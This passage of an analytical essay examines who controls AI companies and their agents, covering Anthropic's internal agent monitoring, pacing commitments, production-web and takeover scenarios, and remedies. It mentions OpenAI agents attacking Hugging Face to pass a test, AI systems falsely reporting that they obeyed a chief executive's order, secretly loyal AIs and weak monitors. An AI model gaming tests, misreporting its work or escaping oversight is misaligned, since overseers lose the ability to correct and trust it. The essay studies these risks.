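People also see very little of what the agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. The low numbers could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss things. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic's staff have formal authority over all of this work, but they can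 have real authority only over the parts they know about.

In an 11-week outside investigation of Anthropic, METR found that human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw some signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon matter more.

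Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible and come from competition.

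Anthropic has set thresholds meant to warn its leaders when AI is speeding up research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought later findings meant that Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A threshold like this limits a company's leaders only if someone else decides whether they have crossed it.

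### Whether rivals leave any room

Anthropic has changed its position on pausing AI development alone. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June, the company argued that a pause by one AI lab would only change which lab was ahead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

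By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second, limiting the pace of progress, would require other companies to take part and probably governments too, partly because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

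In the open statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to the Korean post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Like Amodei, they treat the pace as something no single company can set.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. He said labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make their models safe, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he is right, a company can be careful without waiting for its rivals, and leaders who say competition prevents this are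 making an excuse.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk supported Amodei. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A company that only delays releases would still be competing in private to build more capable models. Unreleased models were behind the acceleration that METR measured.

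Anthropic then slowed some of its research. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others. The delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

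These decisions had drawbacks, but Anthropic's position didn't collapse. The company had a record-breaking stock market debut that month. Its leaders were evidently able to delay for at least six weeks despite competition, just as OpenAI's leaders were able to pause.

The people who run AI companies may have little room to choose otherwise, though. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that new products kept appearing on schedule. The company's filing for its share offering had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, so the announcement wasn't entirely new. The blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. It also mentions a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably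 given up much of a lead of several months.

When AI development speeds up, a company that pauses falls further behind its rivals. If a rival also improves its models at 1.9 times the old rate, then during a six-week pause by Anthropic it makes as much progress as it used to make in about eleven weeks. A lead that was once large enough to cover the delay may no longer be enough.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to make future models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to investor pressure, although Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

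Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The 60- to 90-day waits he recommends would come near that, but the 14-day wait he adopted wouldn't. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since a company could keep using older models to make improvements while it waited.

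Competition can also push companies toward caution. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that these rivals almost always became more interested in the practice. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators soon after Amodei announced it. But a promise is easier to match if neither company has to keep all of it, and Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full access of employees, partly to protect their intellectual property.

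### Companies that run without anyone choosing

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a study of risks from AI to society as a whole, describes an extreme result of such competition called a "production web". Companies first buy AI tools that help managers make more profitable decisions. The tools improve until managers can leave nearly all their work to them, and some companies end up with hardly any people. These companies are faster than those that wait for human decisions, so they increasingly trade with one another. By the time people realise that the web's goals don't fit their own, they depend on it for basic needs and can't shut it down. It may then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

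A watch company could enter such a web one contract at a time. Its AI manager orders screens from a supplier's AI manager, which borrows from an AI-run lender, and shopping agents buy the finished watches. The company's human director could insist on reading every contract, but the company would lose orders while she read. Critch and Russell's story, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, doesn't require an AI to rebel.

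Some people think corporations behaved like this long before AI. The novelist Charles Stross has described them as slow AIs that pursue their own goals through the people who work for them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit make a more exact argument in *Group Agency* (2011), showing how a group that reasons consistently can reach a conclusion its members reject.

A hypothetical board would withdraw a shopping agent only if the agent's bias harms customers, the company can afford to withdraw it, and doing so would solve the problem.

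| | Does the bias harm customers? | Can the company afford it? | Would it solve the problem? | Withdraw the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on the last question, they unanimously keep the agent. If they settle each of the three questions by majority vote and then do what the answers imply, they withdraw it, although all three think that is a mistake.

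However, the directors could look at the result and vote again, or change how they vote. Control depends mostly on whether anyone can change a policy, not on whether anyone chose it. People inside a corporation can also refuse to carry out its policies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the right to dismiss him but couldn't keep him out, because the company needed its employees.

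This reply is weaker for a company whose AI systems do most of the work. If Claude led 90% of Anthropic's research, a threat by researchers to resign would worry the chief executive much less. In the production web, the chief executive would have become unnecessary too.

Another weakness of the story is its assumption that nobody outside the companies can stop them while they still depend on human institutions. AI companies need chips, electricity, bank accounts and access to other people's shops, and Amazon has already shown how a single company can shut an agent out. A production web would have to grow for a long time in view of people who could interrupt it. Critch and Russell would presumably answer that each of those people also has a competitor.

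### Governments, boards and shareholders

Governments can bind AI companies, at least for a while. The clearest case is the US order in June that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Market pressure doesn't explain the order, and it took effect without the agreement of the users it cut off.

The European Union has more general powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, which is large enough for a board to take seriously. But the rules mainly concern documentation, copyright and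 very large risks, and they give the Commission no general power to decide which watch an agent should buy.

A law can also change a company's paperwork more than its conduct. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He worries that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports while ignoring the requirement's purpose. This would be harder if an auditor had the power to reject a report.

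The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an even weaker legal constraint. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored it would be embarrassed but would not face a court order.

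Amodei has asked for much stricter rules. According to Mynavi News, the principles he published in November would let authorities block the release of a dangerous model, stop a company from training it or using it internally, and extend the waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next. He wants states to remain free to pass tougher laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

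A chief executive who asks for a law may believe acting alone would do his company too much harm, or he may want to restrict his rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. For that reason, Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A rule that applied to every company, with a regulator to enforce it, would at least take the decision away from the leader.

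Governments may not want to intervene. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, contrasts frightened companies with governments that reject their fears. Trump dismissed the dangers as a hoax, and Chinese state media described the call to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. But a government can decline to use its power without losing it, and the June order is a reason to think the US government still has plenty.

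Anthropic now has thousands of shareholders, who could make it harder for its leaders to slow down. The company warned investors in its filing that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet the shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with his essay. It still suggests that investors didn't consider a six-week delay a serious loss, though they might see a six-month delay differently.

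### How to recognise a real choice

A delay is better evidence that a company's leaders can choose if an outsider knew the original date. Anthropic could give METR its planned training dates in advance and let METR publish any changes. Amodei has said that the company will postpone pretraining again if its safeguards aren't ready in January. If it postponed just after a rival had released a stronger model, and kept to that decision as customers left, it would be hard to argue that competition determines what its leaders do. An on-time start would be harder to interpret, because the safeguards might be ready.

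Records of how often managers overrule AI advice would help too, but managers might rarely overrule it because it is good. A company could therefore slip 100 deliberately bad proposals into the recommendations its managers receive. Some might suggest a shopping model that earns more commission by ignoring customers' instructions. Rejecting 90 of the proposals would show that the managers have real authority over such decisions, while approving 90 would show that their approval is mostly a formality. The proposals would have to concern goals as well as methods, because a manager might catch every coding error and still let the AI choose what to build.

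Judging how much power a legal order has over a company requires a comparison like Dahl's, between what the company does under the order and what it would have done anyway. If a law required outside evaluators, Anthropic's compliance would be weak evidence of the law's power, because Anthropic had already invited them. The response of a company that had refused them would be better evidence.

The strongest test would be an order that only one government imposed. Suppose a European regulator, under consumer or competition law, told a provider to stop its agents favouring a watch brand. If the agents stopped in Europe but kept favouring it in the United States, the regulator would have changed the company's conduct, and the company would have shown that it could change its agents. If the company tried to comply and the agents still favoured the brand, the regulator would have authority over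 the company, but neither would control what the agents bought.

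## Can one outcome lead to the other, and do they need different remedies?

A company that can't stop its agents favouring a watch brand may have been able to control them a few years earlier. A pattern that nobody chose can also give a few people control, by leaving them as the only ones able to change it. So a regulator who correctly identifies who is in control one year could apply the wrong remedy the next.

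### How leaders could lose what they gained

Loyal AI systems could free a leader from having to win over generals, officials or directors. Stead and Hobbs call this "unitary leadership". The leader might also need far fewer staff. According to *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that, in the extreme case, almost all global power could end up with one person.

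A leader who replaces her staff with AI systems also loses the people who check whether her orders are carried out. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company replaces the 200 people who work on its shopping agent with AI systems. For a year she has more control than ever, because nobody argues and every order takes effect within the hour. In the second year, she tells the systems to stop the agent from favouring a watch brand. They report that they have done so, and the AI system she uses to check their reports agrees. But the agent still favours the brand, and she no longer employs anyone who could tell her.

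Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in government. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law says, and any human review of the answers may also rely on AI. Rulers may like AI officials because they don't take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues add that this holds only if somebody successfully controls the systems. A ruler will find that hard to confirm after dismissing the officials who understood how the systems worked.

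War could speed this up. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that decision-makers in conflicts may grant AI systems riskier permissions, such as the power to issue commands. The paper also says AI could strengthen institutions by improving their records and reducing corruption, depending on whether the AI supports or replaces human oversight.

A ruler's death could also end human control. *Extreme power concentration* describes AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person and pass this loyalty on to later generations of AI. If that person died without naming a successor, the systems might keep following her last instructions, which nobody could change.

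To find out whether a chief executive still has control, an auditor could ask her to give a harmless order, such as having the agents favour a different watch for a week. The auditor would then check what the agents bought against watchmakers' delivery records, not the company's own reports. If her orders no longer change what the agents buy, she has lost control. If a senior engineer's orders still do, control has only moved to another person. If nobody's orders do, no human has control.

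### How dependence could hand control to a few

A few people could also gain control of a market that nobody was running. Stead and Hobbs expect that societies could become dependent on AI, either because they can't function without it or because the alternatives disappear. In the watch market, shops might lay off their buyers, and review sites might close for lack of readers. If the agents then stopped ordering from small shops for no apparent reason, only the providers would have the models, records and engineers to investigate. Although they never planned to control the market, they could then decide whether to repair it and what to ask for in return.

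Many businesses already depend on a few providers. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) cites an estimate that companies paid more than $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. Nine out of ten companies that joined the start-up programme Y Combinator in summer 2025 had built their business around AI, and nearly all of these relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

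One provider has also used this dependence against a competitor. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company moving toward a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler call this power to cut off access a kill switch.

What a provider gets in return for helping shows whether it has turned dependence into control. A provider that repairs the agents when small shops complain has behaved like any other supplier. But if it withholds repairs until the shops adopt its payment system or the government drops an investigation, and they give in, it has got its way despite their resistance.

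Dependence may also make it hard to know whether to resist. *Extreme power concentration* imagines a United States in 2032 where AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them, but drops the idea after economic forecasts indicate that blocking it could collapse the economy. The forecasts all came from AI systems that run on technology from one of the merging companies and are subtly biased towards it. A forecast from an unrelated system might have revealed the bias, but the government has no unrelated system that is equally capable.

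The story is invented, and nobody knows how likely such events are. In the forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar says she wishes people better understood the relative importance of deliberate power grabs and gradual disempowerment.

### Does it matter who took the control away?

A runner who can't choose her watch may not care whether a company or nobody is responsible. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment that help show when she should care. The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions are also useful in slower cases.

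- **Domination** means that someone has illegitimate power over others and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but she doesn't dominate the players if they have agreed to it and she uses it to help them.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and do things they find meaningful.
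- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

If a provider's staff make the runner's agent buy a worse watch because it earns them a commission, they dominate her in a small way. If the agent's preference for that watch came from training and nobody can remove it, it's hard to say who is dominating her. She isn't incapacitated in either case, because she has a working watch. Losing control over the choice of a watch is too minor to count as disenfranchisement, but a similar loss of control over energy supplies or armies would be serious enough to count.

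A dictator who made every important decision would dominate everyone else, but he wouldn't disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be deciding. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. A democracy's citizens would lose influence they had been using, while the dictator's subjects would have little to lose and might even be better off. But if they had hoped to overthrow him, they would lose the chance to gain control through revolution.

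Someone always loses when one party dominates another, but a party can become more capable without anyone else losing. Bales gives the example of a researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer while her patients become healthier. AI systems could similarly become far more capable without leaving people less able to live well. People would be worse off if the systems took scarce land or energy from them or used their new abilities to dominate people.

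A reason to prefer human rulers to AI is that people can vote them out, persuade them or outlive them, and a company's leaders can lose a lawsuit. But these protections weaken as leaders come to need other people less. Stead and Hobbs add that societies have often changed course because a leader died or values gradually shifted, and that values built into AI systems could persist through both.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas AI developers can try to reward only good behaviour and can watch their systems much more closely. Human rulers may also be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely for AI.

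Davidson recognises that a group's average behaviour may be a poor guide to how those who seize power behave. As an invented example, suppose a panel scores moral character from 0 to 100. Of 100 AI systems, 90 score 80 and 10 score 5, for an average of 72.5. Of 100 people, 80 score 55 and 20 score 20, for an average of 48. But if only those who scored below 30 would seize power, the AI systems that did so would average 5, compared with 20 for the people.

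Davidson replies that an AI's willingness to seize power depends more on whether it accepts human control and respects the law than on its long-term goals. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but they might still have given it fairly good goals. He is less sure about future systems, which may spend most of their training on automatically scored tasks and relatively little on learning to be kind and honest. The attack on Hugging Face by agents trying to pass a test makes this worry more serious than when he wrote.

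When the note appeared on LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several forum members had already considered the question and decided that a human takeover was probably better.

Both sides compare rulers, who have goals that can be good or bad. A habit of buying one watch has no goals, so the comparison is of little use for judging a loss of control by drift. Whether anyone can still put things right probably matters more to the runner, and Sienicki and Sienicki also judge concentrated power by this standard. By that measure, a harmless pattern that nobody can change is more alarming than a greedy company that a court can still stop.

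### Matching the remedy to the problem

If a few companies have gained control, the natural remedies weaken their hold on users. The Open Markets Institute wants AI agents that do the work of human agents to owe their clients the same duties, and to be audited. The runner could then have a legal claim against a provider whose agent bought her a worse watch to earn a commission. The institute also wants different companies' services to work together (interoperability), which would make it easier for her to use another company's agent.

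Ramzanali and Wheeler want to protect businesses that build products on another company's model. They would bar model providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy the customers' products. They compare these limits to the rules that once made railways and telephone companies serve everyone on equal terms. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bans some similar practices by large platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

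*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, by Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, proposes a more radical change, which is to give people "agent advocates" that users control and that have no obligations to any platform. An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It would probably need an open-weight model, because the supplier of a closed model could change its strategy. The paper also calls for governments to help provide affordable computing power, because personal devices may be unable to run capable agents for some time. Few people would build their own advocates, so small companies would supply most of them.

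If no human has control, the remedies have to keep people involved. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in some fields, and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. They also suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people's incomes and subsidise human participation in important industries.

They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. If a human check costs $3 per order, a retailer with a million orders can save $3 million by skipping the check. Countries that enforce the rules may also fall behind countries that don't.

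Most of these remedies work much better for one problem than for the other.

| Remedy | If a few companies have control | If no human has control |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty to users | Users can take action against a company that steers them. | The company may be unable to make its agents obey. |
| Interoperability and bans on discrimination | Rivals can reach users more easily. | Users may switch to agents with the same habits. |
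| Agent advocates | Users depend less on a platform's goodwill. | They help only if advocates follow their users reliably. |
| Required human decisions | The company's own managers may be the people who decide. | Someone can still refuse, given enough time and information. |
| Limits on AI ownership of assets | The company keeps its own wealth. | AI systems can't build up wealth that no human directs. |
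| Taxes on AI revenue | The company keeps less of its gains. | People have more money, but no more control over the agents. |

A regulator who mistook a model's uncontrolled habit for company policy might break the provider into five companies, but each would start with a copy of the same model, so all five agents would buy the same watch. A regulator who made the reverse mistake might require the runner to approve every purchase, but she would then be approving whichever watch earned the company a commission.

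Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. These resemble agent advocates, so people who disagree about the problem can support the same remedy. But if a delegate bargains too fast for its user to follow, it could become another system the user can't check. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty.

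### When one remedy undoes another

Giving everyone a capable agent would weaken the dominant companies, but it would also remove some of the ways people can stop an agent. OpenAI could shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, though slowly, because they were running on machines it controlled. Nobody could do the same with an open-weight model running on a million laptops. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a decentralised economy of agents would be "riskier" than one of platform agents.

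Suppose a million people use an agent, and its developer discovers a fault that makes it buy the wrong watch. If the developer hosts the agent, it can correct every copy at once. If people run their own copies and 80% of them install the correction, 200,000 faulty agents remain. If each of those buys one $180 watch over the next year, they will spend $36 million in total. But if the million people had used ten unrelated models, a fault in one might have affected only 100,000 of them. Decentralisation therefore protects people against one company's mistakes, but makes those mistakes harder to correct.

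Kapoor and colleagues would replace some of the lost stopping points with new ones. Each agent would carry credentials showing what it can do and which person or company answers for it. Digital clearinghouses, somewhat like today's payment systems, would watch for fraud and collusion between agents. A clearinghouse could presumably refuse an agent whose owner hadn't installed the fix for a known fault. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But a clearinghouse that every agent had to use could still exclude people or charge them too much.

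The ban on discrimination by model providers creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to its models, and the same power could stop a customer whose agent was breaking into other companies' systems. Ramzanali and Wheeler's proposed ban covers only unjust discrimination, so it could still let providers cut off dangerous customers. But providers would then have a reason to describe their competitors as dangerous, much as Amazon's security complaints about Muse may also protect its business. One solution would be to let a provider cut off access immediately but require it to justify the decision to a regulator within a few days.

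Limits on AI ownership conflict with a proposal to make agents easier to hold responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so a court may be unable to tell which one caused a harm. They propose "algorithmic corporations", run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. Each corporation could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its AI managers would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, whatever those were, so the threat of losing these resources would give them a reason to obey the law.

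Algorithmic corporations could leave AI systems managing a large share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues want to prevent. Arbel and colleagues respond that without such corporations, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax the corporations' wealth and redistribute it, and people could vote to keep AI out of critical industries. Both measures depend on voters keeping their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will once governments no longer need their work or taxes.

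Taxes on AI revenue may also work against decentralisation. Three large providers are easy to tax, but a free AI agent on the runner's laptop earns no revenue to tax. A government that relied on the tax would have a financial reason to protect the large providers, even if it also wanted people to depend on them less.

The conflict would be less severe if whoever could stop an agent couldn't also choose what it buys. The runner's bank can refuse a payment, but it can't make her agent buy a particular watch. A clearinghouse could likewise have the authority to suspend an agent but no say in how it ranks products. It would still have some power, because a body that can stop every agent can demand something in return for not doing so. Competing clearinghouses would be less able to make such demands, but a faulty agent that one refused could go to another.
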